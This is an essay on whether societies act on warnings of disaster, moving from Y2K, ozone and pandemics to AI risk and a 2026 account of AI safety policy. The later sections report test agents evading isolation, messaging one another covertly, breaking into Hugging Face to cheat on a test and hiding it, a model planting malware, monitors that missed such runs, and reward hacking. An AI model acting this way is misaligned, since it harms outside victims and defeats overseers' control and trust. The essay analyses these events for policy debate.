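In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that people who forecast disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avert them. He called this error "sleepwalk bias" because these forecasters imagine governments and companies sleepwalking into trouble. One likely cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Another is that forecasters often confuse a prediction of what will happen with a warning about what will happen unless somebody acts, as climate researchers did when they treated the extreme scenario RCP8.5 as the expected future.

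Scott Adams, the cartoonist who created *Dilbert*, made the much stronger claim that people always escape a disaster they can see approaching slowly. His examples included famine from overpopulation and the end of oil. Because his rule allows no exceptions, leaded gasoline is enough to refute it. That case doesn't refute Schubert, who claimed only that forecasters are too gloomy on average and allowed that other errors might outweigh this bias. But Schubert's examples, such as Marx's prediction of a bloody revolution, were hand-picked too. A proper test would need a representative set of old warnings.

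### How a forecast can defeat itself

Such a test would be difficult because a forecast can change the outcome. In an example from *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, climate scientists predict extreme warming, and alarmed governments adopt strong policies that make it less likely. The scientists then look wrong because governments acted on their forecast.

Suppose a disaster has a 60 percent chance if nobody expects it, and each percentage point in a trusted forecast prompts enough preventive work to lower that chance by half a point. If the forecaster announces 60 percent, the true chance falls to 30 percent. If she allows for this and announces 30 percent, people relax and the true chance rises to 45 percent. Only a forecast of 40 percent matches the true chance, since 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. A reader pointed out in a comment on the essay that such a matching forecast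 exists whenever the response changes smoothly with the forecast.

The essay recommends conditional forecasts instead. The forecaster could say that the chance is 60 percent if nobody acts and 30 percent if governments carry out a particular plan. She can then warn people without giving up accuracy, and readers can see how much the plan would lower the chance.

### The year 2000 bug

The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is a popular example of a self-defeating forecast. Programmers in the 1960s saved scarce memory by storing only the last two digits of the year, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes a 104-year-old American who was born in "88" and was invited in 1992 to join a class of four-year-olds.

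The Computer History Museum credits Bob Bemer, a programmer who helped develop the standard code for storing text, with the first public warning about the Year 2000 problem, in 1971. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, he repeated it in 1979 and was only mocked. Most repairs came between about 1995 and 1999. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) puts American spending at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates go as high as $500 billion. When 2000 arrived, some Medicare payments were late and some credit card companies charged customers twice, but nothing important stopped working for long.

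Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, because those who did little fared about as well as those who did more. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and many small businesses waited for something to break and then fixed it. The consulting firm Gartner had expected about 35 percent of failures to occur in 1999. Since no critical system was reported to have failed that year, Quiggin thinks people should have expected few serious failures in 2000.

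The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with UN and World Bank support, replied that late starters had benefited from other people's work. Automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents, and engineers had learned which devices they could safely ignore. The Senate committee added that some organizations had set their clocks back or switched to manual operation.

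Tests on unrepaired systems are better evidence because they show what would have happened without the repairs. Thomas reports that when Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant to December 31, 1999, the security system would not let anyone in or out. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates. Roughly three of those had faults, and Kraft would have had to shut down any process whose controller failed. Across all embedded chips, tests in late 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower than experts had predicted a year earlier.

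None of these judges was neutral. Thomas had led the accounting firm Deloitte's international Y2K services, the cooperation center was assessing its own work, and the economist Quiggin had publicly doubted the threat in 1999. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin complains that nobody ever evaluated the spending properly. But each side concedes part of the other's case. Quiggin accepts that the repairs succeeded in large organizations whose critical systems depended on dates, and Thomas describes suppliers who refused to certify equipment that had never contained a clock, forcing customers to replace it. The bug probably threatened payrolls, pensions and banks, but not civilization, and people also spent a great deal on things that would have worked anyway.

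Quiggin has a good explanation for the overspending. A manager who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure, but one who recommended full repairs could claim credit if nothing went wrong. Politicians usually get no credit for prevention, but in this case everyone knew when the danger would arrive and who was responsible for each computer.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two large collections of old warnings. Its *Twelve late lessons* draws conclusions from the 14 case studies in the first collection, published in 2001. Many years or decades usually passed between the first credible warning and effective action, and sometimes more than a century. Warnings about asbestos, for example, date from 1898, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999.

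These cases show how long a delay can last but not how common delays are, because the editors were collecting missed warnings. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they thought suitable. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added more missed warnings and a chapter on false alarms.

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of overreacting. About a third were real dangers, including acid rain, which Aaron Wildavsky, the defender of trial and error, had considered little or no threat in America. Scientists had not settled whether another third were dangerous. Only four were clearly false alarms: warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US reluctance to allow irradiated food, extra corn planting in 1971 against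 a disease that did not return, and a 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu.

Four in 88 is not the rate of false alarms, however, because Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if regulators had acted and scientists were later highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist. A critic on the website of Cambridge Network, a British business group, objects that these criteria leave out every scare that never led to regulation. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is one example. Vaccination fell in Britain, but no regulator restricted the vaccine.

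A response can also be sensible even if the harm never comes. In January 1976, a new influenza virus resembling the one from 1918 infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The government committed $135 million and vaccinated 40 million people, and the campaign led to some deaths. No epidemic followed. But the 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the $135 million was worth spending if the chance of a pandemic was above 7 percent, leaving aside the vaccine's side effects. One adviser had suggested the more cautious plan of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread.

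Historians tend to start from famous disasters or rescues. They therefore miss harms that nobody traced to a cause, which makes the record look too good, and small dangers that somebody quietly fixed, which makes it look too bad. The record also can't include an ignored warning that led to human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. Luck can also be mistaken for competence. If industry had built its products around bromine instead of chlorine, pessimists might now cite the ozone layer as a failure.

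### Counting the cases

The table applies the same definitions to all eight warnings.

| Danger | First credible warning | Response lag | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1979 | 47 years so far | Partly used |
| Pandemics | 2003 | Still unfinished in most countries when COVID-19 arrived, after 17 years | Partly used |
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | About 20 years | Used, though some thinning came first |
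| Acid rain | 1967 | About 30 years | Partly used |
| Leaded gasoline in the United States | 1925 | About 60 years | Partly used |
| Asteroids over one kilometer | 1980 | 31 years | Used |
| Year 2000 bug | 1971 | About 28 years | Used, though the danger was smaller than forecast |
| Tobacco | 1950 | More than 50 years | Partly used |

The tobacco figure is the roughest. It runs to the 2000s, when many rich countries banned smoking in indoor public places.

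The verdicts on acid rain and the year 2000 bug are especially doubtful. Europe and the United States eventually cut most of the pollution that causes acid rain, so a generous judge might count it as a success. A strict judge might not count the year 2000 bug, because there may have been little to avert. The next table shows how much these choices matter. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely before looking at the cases. With *s* successes in *n* cases, the best estimate of the rate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

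| Cases counted | Successes | Best estimate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change and pandemics only | 0 of 2 | 25% | 1–71% |
| All eight, strict judge | 2 of 8 | 30% | 7–60% |
| All eight, verdicts as above | 3 of 8 | 40% | 14–70% |
| All eight, generous judge | 4 of 8 | 50% | 21–79% |

The critics are right that two cases prove very little, since two failures are compatible with a success rate of 70 percent. But adding the other six cases raises the strict judge's estimate by only five points, which is too little to support the optimists. Removing the year 2000 bug as a false alarm leaves two successes in seven cases and an estimate of 33 percent. The uncertainty is also wider than these ranges, which assume that the cases are independent and fairly chosen.

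### What separated the successes?

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen when three things coincide: people recognize a problem, experts have a workable solution ready, and politics are favorable. Together these open a policy window, which may soon close. A comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests five more specific conditions that help a shock produce an international agreement:

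- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring countries together;
- clear evidence of what caused the harm;
- harm that crosses borders;
- political interests that favor cooperation;
- a solution that is ready to use.

Acid rain, which was not in that comparison, fits the conditions well. The harm crossed borders from the start, but governments agreed to binding cuts only after they also had a convention, measurements of where the sulfur went, and West Germany's support.

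The year 2000 bug met all five conditions, and countries cooperated without a treaty. About 120 of them sent delegates to a UN meeting in December 1998. John Koskinen, who led the American effort, later said that probably half "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 countries took part in the next meeting, six months later, and nearly all had serious national programs by then. The cooperation center credited the common threat and countries' dependence on one another's systems.

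The other three cases fit less well. The United States removed lead from gasoline although the harm was mostly domestic, and it searched for large asteroids without any treaty. Cigarette smoke rarely crosses a border, yet WHO's members adopted a tobacco treaty in 2003. Cross-border harm gives countries a reason to negotiate, but governments can act without it.

Most of the eight cases fit a simpler pattern, in which societies acted in time when those who paid for prevention also benefited from it. Fixing the year 2000 bug cost far more than replacing CFCs, but each company was protecting its own business. The United States also stood to gain from its own work on ozone and asteroids. With acid rain, lead, tobacco and climate change, much of the cost fell on countries or companies that would gain little themselves.

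Pandemics are the main exception. A country that stockpiles masks mostly protects its own people, yet many let their stocks run down. Unlike the year 2000 bug, a pandemic has no date by which everyone must be ready. But eight cases are too few to establish any of these explanations. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so anyone who looks for a pattern in eight cases will probably find one.

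## How far do these cases carry over to AI?

AI has more in common with profitable products such as leaded gasoline than with COVID-19. It will probably leave less time to respond than any of the earlier cases did. But unlike those cases, it threatens the leaders who would have to respond, which might make them act sooner.

### Is AI like a pandemic?

Rohin Shah, replying to Krakovna in 2020, argued that COVID-19 had posed new kinds of problems, which he did not expect AI to do. In earlier epidemics, for example, a country short of masks could buy them from one without the disease, but in 2020 nearly everyone was short at once. Shah expected the causes of misalignment to change little as AI became more powerful, even as their effects got much worse. Researchers could therefore study those causes in weak systems before anyone built a dangerous one.

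Raemon, a moderator of the online forum LessWrong, where they were debating, answered that the main failures of early 2020 involved nothing new. US regulators slowed the expansion of testing. Hospitals put off reusing protective equipment although they could see a shortage coming, and governments waited weeks to declare lockdowns that simple arithmetic already justified. Krakovna added that anyone planning for a respiratory pandemic could have predicted the mask shortage. Shah edited his comment to acknowledge that institutions had failed at known problems too, but he kept his other objections.

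Another reader doubted that weak systems would show every important fault. Shah replied that this depends on how broadly people describe a fault. In one experiment, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Developers could treat this as a quirk of one game or as a sign that AI systems pursue the score they are given rather than the goal behind it. Only the broader lesson would help with stronger systems. Governments drew too narrow a lesson from SARS, and developers could make the same mistake even if Shah is right that the causes will stay the same.

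Shah argued that a two-month response would be quick enough in a slow takeoff, but he based this on how governments act once people are dying. As Krakovna noted, the poor preparation before 2020 is the closer match for a slow takeoff. Shah also expected that it would probably have no single crisis to speed up decisions, which weakens his argument considerably.

Shah's remaining objection was that people can choose not to deploy a dangerous AI system, whereas they can only respond to a new disease. Krakovna pointed out that people can prevent some pandemics by limiting contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed, but said these measures only lower the odds. The difference is real, but having a choice doesn't mean people will use it promptly. The three longest delays among the eight cases involved leaded gasoline, tobacco and fossil fuels, all of which their sellers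 were free to stop selling.

Krakovna found some reason for hope in a later review of the original essay, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. Governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant in late 2021 than they had to the original virus. This suggests that they may improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones, and small AI disasters could give them that practice. But they repeated some mistakes. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, and both Britain and Canada imposed travel bans when Omicron was already spreading at home.

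### Would there be enough time?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the warning about the ozone layer and took about 20 years to adopt adequate controls. That was the fastest completed response among the eight cases. By Davidson's estimates, an AI takeoff has only about a one in five chance of lasting even ten years.

The last part of a takeoff could be the fastest, because AI systems that are good at AI research would help build their successors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments, one of the main skills in such research. Each of 20 AI models proposed experiments for eight research problems, such as how to train a small language model. A separate AI coder, the same one every time, ran the experiments on a single chip. The study then compared how much computing time the models and human experts needed to reach the same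 result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best expert on each problem. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

At the newer rate, efficiency grows 16-fold in a year, about as long as a legislature might spend on one bill. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration. The problems also came with quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though a sample of four is too small to rule out chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component.

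Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skills they did not measure, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, will improve just as quickly. Counting from 2023, when the heads of the leading AI companies warned of extinction, the warning period would be about seven years with the original date and about five and a half with the new one. Counting from an earlier warning would lengthen the warning period and the response lag by the same amount.

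Optimists reply that people take near threats more seriously than distant ones. The year 2000 bug supports this view, since programmers did most of the repairs in the five years before the deadline and finished on time. But the programmers had a fixed deadline and knew how to make the repairs. Nobody knows the deadline for AI, and researchers still don't know how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

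People may also ignore a deadly threat if they feel helpless. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a paper on the history of nuclear weapons, cites surveys from the Cold War and later in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them. Yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems, because they saw it as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

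### Would leaders act to save themselves?

Politicians could put off action on lead or climate change without much danger to themselves. According to the 2026 essay that rejects the comparison with past cases, AI is different because it could kill the politicians too, so they will treat it like a possible war once they understand this. The essay's main example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. A few large powers also control most of the AI industry, so an agreement on AI would need far fewer parties than a climate treaty.

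But those governments went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, President Harry Truman was only half persuaded by calls for international control, and Joseph Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, countries had built their defenses around the bomb and found it hard to give up. Each generation of leaders is also protected by nuclear deterrence while passing most of the risk on to later ones. Nuclear war, like a severe pandemic, is unlikely during any one leader's term. The risk from AI could likewise seem tolerable in any one period.

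Leaders' fear for their own lives has helped stop them from using nuclear weapons since 1945, but it did not stop them from building the weapons. If the main danger from AI is how people use it, that restraint is encouraging. If simply building a superintelligent system would be fatal, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the nuclear record is a bad sign.

Rivals might restrain one another without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Its advantage is that it would rely on self-interest, but countries would have to detect a dangerous project in time and agree on what counts as one. Others distrust the comparison with nuclear weapons. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns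 that the comparison could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

### Would people recognize the warning?

One of Krakovna's critics expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars, whereas in early 2020 it took careful analysis to show that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu. Krakovna replied that people could see AI transforming the economy and still miss the danger. For example, someone with a helpful household robot might conclude that AI is harmless because the robot has never tried to take over the world.

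Yudkowsky and Soares expect weak AI systems to give only ambiguous warnings, and superintelligent ones to give none, because a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they recall that people around 2010 expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in tests, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the reaction as "a collective shrug". They also doubt that developers could learn enough from a clear failure. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA engineers worked out the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers usually can't trace the cause, so they retrain it until the behavior becomes rare.

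The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that people have to infer that an event is a warning shot and can't simply observe it. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so people can take it as proof either that the system is dangerous or that it is safe. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users. It could not carry out its threats, so people turned them into jokes. Accident investigators use the term "normalization of deviance" for a similar habit, in which people get used to the small failures that precede an accident because those failures do no harm.

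*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a warning shot mostly influences people who have already thought about what it would mean. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful that warning shots will come, because AI has developed less suddenly than early safety researchers expected. But it warns that almost nobody is planning how to use them.

Branwen's problem is serious, but people can reduce it by agreeing in advance on what would count as a warning. Astronomers had already decided that a 1 percent chance of impact would trigger an alert, so nobody had to argue about whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 warranted one. Governments could likewise decide in advance which AI behavior would require them to act.

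Another 2026 essay sets out what a warning shot would need in order to lead to effective action. Such an event would have to:

- be likely to happen;
- come early enough for people to respond;
- make a strong impression;
- happen suddenly, before people can get used to it;
- surprise people enough to change their minds;
- look like the result of AI;
- turn people against further AI development;
- find a workable policy ready, with people in a position to promote it.

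A pandemic created with AI would be sudden and frightening, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped, since they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack on fuel or water supplies would be easier to connect to AI, but people already expect such attacks and would probably respond by buying AI defenses. Armies are adopting AI gradually, and a spectacular success in battle would make other armies want it too.

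The essay concludes that a warning shot may never lead to an adequate response. It favors halting the development of more advanced AI, so its bar for an adequate response is high. Its list of conditions for an effective warning shot is also stricter than history suggests. The ozone hole grew over more than a decade and hardly anyone felt its effects, but its discovery still helped turn a 50 percent cut in CFCs into a ban.

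### Who gains from going ahead?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Nuclear weapons brought no such profits, and they required uranium and advanced centrifuges, which a few powers could control. One participant in a discussion of *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that AI will be harder to contain because better software keeps reducing the hardware it needs.

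A company that stops alone gives up all its profits for a small gain in safety. If each of five companies has a separate 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 10 percent. When one company stops, the risk falls only to about 8 percent, and it may not fall at all if rivals take over its customers and chips. Governments that fear falling behind another country face a similar problem, but they could do more about it than the companies because they can impose the same rules on every company within their borders.

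*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* finds that AI risks are easier to address than climate change in some ways. Replacing the world's energy system costs many trillions of dollars, and AI safety measures would cost far less. Many people in the AI industry also admit the danger, while for decades few in the oil industry did. But solar power eventually became cheaper than coal, whereas safe AI may never be more profitable than unsafe AI. The cost comparison also leaves out the benefits people would lose if safety required delaying powerful AI, such as earlier cures for diseases.

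### AI and the five conditions

Soares considers AI a harder problem than pandemics and therefore expects governments to fail at it too. One critic replied that governments sometimes succeed at harder tasks and fail at easier ones. The United States helped produce new vaccines within a year but had failed at the much simpler task of replacing its masks. The five conditions for an international agreement are a better guide than difficulty alone, and the table applies them to AI and to the ozone treaty.

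| Condition | Ozone in 1987 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An institution that can bring countries together | Met: the UN Environment Programme had worked on ozone for ten years | Partly met: the UN has a scientific panel, but there is no global treaty on advanced AI for it to support |
| Clear evidence of the cause | Partly met: scientists could measure chlorine but not yet explain the hole | Not met: no catastrophic loss of control has happened, and experts disagree about whether one could |
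| Harm that crosses borders | Met | Met |
| Political interests that favor cooperation | Partly met: the United States stood to gain, but Europe was reluctant | Mostly not met: every country wants to survive, but rivals fear falling behind |
| A solution that is ready | Partly met: companies expected substitutes within about five years | Partly met: governments could limit the largest AI projects, but nobody can guarantee control of highly autonomous systems |

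AI does worse than ozone did on three of the five conditions, though ozone did not meet them all either. Evidence will be the hardest condition to improve in time, because a catastrophic loss of control would prove the risk only after the harm was done. But countries negotiating over AI could start with something narrower that they can measure, as the ozone negotiators did with chlorine. They might use test results, such as how often a system deceives its developers, if they trusted one another's tests.

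## What has been done with the warnings about AI so far?

Governments and companies have responded to the warnings about AI sooner than to most of the earlier ones, but mostly with voluntary measures. The European Union and California legally require developers of the most capable systems to assess or disclose risks, but they don't limit how powerful these systems may become. In 2026, AI systems broke into real companies' computers during tests. The break-ins alarmed politicians and led AI companies to pause some of their work, but had not led to a new federal law in the United States by early December.

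### The first rules

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, but committed the signatories to little beyond more research and meetings. OpenAI supported government licenses for powerful models at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. International meetings have since turned from safety toward investment and adoption.

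The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the law's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal left in place the duties most relevant to loss of control.

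California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow those practices, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A fine that size would hardly matter to OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking investment in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

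The law also depends heavily on how companies word their own promises. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI said it had complied and that the language in its safety framework was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

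Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes a 2025 Senate plan to withhold broadband money from states unless they accepted a ten-year moratorium on regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan.

### The break-ins of 2026

For months, the White House dismissed concerns about AI and national security. Attitudes in Washington began to change before any break-in became public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

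The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran many copies as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and tried to keep them offline and isolated from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used a shared internal server to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test.

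*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony on the incident's scale from Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Painter said they also spent days trying to hide their cheating. The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

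No human directed the attack, and it did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that OpenAI would also check their method. Some agents recognized the activity as unethical and refused to join.

OpenAI missed early signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related server failure in July did not know how significant this was. The alert that uncovered the attack came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

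OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30 Anthropic reported that it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. In August it found a fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. The models' instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left the models connected to the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.

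Anthropic at first called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had revised this view. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued. They concluded that its reasoning was biased and its actions were reckless, but they found no attempt to conceal what it did. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and in September Google confirmed similar break-ins by its Gemini model.

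### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a type of training, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company now requires automated monitoring of what its stronger models write as they reason, in tests and in training that involves tools. After one of the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

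Anthropic also paused some tests and training, set stricter conditions for outside testers and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. But not all of its recent safety work was a response to the break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its largest security push began in April, when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That spring, it also froze changes to its main training tasks for about a month and found problems with more than 10 percent of the tasks.

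These measures took time and money, so they are better evidence of concern than a signed statement. But a company can reverse them at any time. On September 29, about a month after publishing its report on Hugging Face, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. That month, ARI (2026), which advocates for AI regulation, joined other organizations in a letter to Senate leaders calling for mandatory government standards, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

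### The response in Washington

President Trump chose to let AI companies regulate themselves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

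The administration then set up a task force, which began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, though the accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and control standards and board reviews are to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

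Congress has moved more slowly, though faster than usual. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced a bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill's sponsors had released a draft of the wider package in early June, so the bill was probably not just a reaction to that admission. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had passed committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

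The break-ins had a clearer effect on oversight. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a Republican-led Senate investigation of OpenAI. Democrats also sent questions. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety company Apollo Research told senators "These are our warning shots" at a hearing on September 30.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

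- The revised FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

Opinion in Congress has moved toward leaving state AI laws in place. The Senate plan of 2025 would have discouraged state AI rules for ten years. The June 2026 draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws.

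### Calls to slow down

In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea.

In November Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. The laws might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

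Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford compliance more easily than newcomers and a slowdown would help whichever company is ahead. But Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic too. A company can also have selfish reasons for giving an accurate warning, so the charge is little help in judging whether AI is dangerous.

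The public mostly favors slowing down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. In all five surveys that Our World in Data compared in November, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. In one of them, a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. These polls don't measure how much people would give up for safety. Cold War surveys found that many people feared nuclear war without treating it as an urgent problem.

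### The case against restraint

Opponents of a slowdown worry most about China. At the September hearing Senator Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let AI agents run out of control. If he is right, China has its own reasons to keep AI under control, but it might not accept the same limits as the United States. Trump argues that a slowdown would mean losing benefits. He expects AI to outdo the Industrial Revolution and has promised not to "stifle" it.

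Others think the break-ins call for better defenses. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, takes almost the opposite view to those who want tighter control of AI. He argues in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no company can make AI safe by working in secret, and that every defender needs broad access to it. Some defenses are simple. In a case described at the Senate hearing, an AI system helped an attacker try thousands of passwords at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but the attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords.

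The incidents are also weaker evidence of runaway AI than the headlines implied. The companies had asked the models to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* says Anthropic's disclosure may have been partly marketing. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's instructions and software could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such tests. It calculated that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. If ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the harm, companies can learn from such failures without stopping development.

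That argument is stronger for the past incidents than for future ones. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the case as one where nothing real was at stake. A different monitor, which can block actions as they happen, caught it. Hobbhahn also told senators that researchers had already seen a model reason in ways people could not fully understand, and that nobody has a reliable solution. Monitoring that depends on reading a model's reasoning may therefore get worse as models improve.

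### Was there a collective shrug?

In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the reaction to AI's warning signs as a collective shrug. This was too harsh on Europe, where rules for the most capable models took effect that same month, but it fit the United States better. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they also predicted that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news".

That prediction by Yudkowsky and Soares was wrong. The Hugging Face attack was major news and led to a Senate hearing and a lawsuit. The two had suggested that people ignored the earlier signs partly because those signs came from contrived laboratory tests. The 2026 incidents had real victims, so the stronger reaction fits that explanation.

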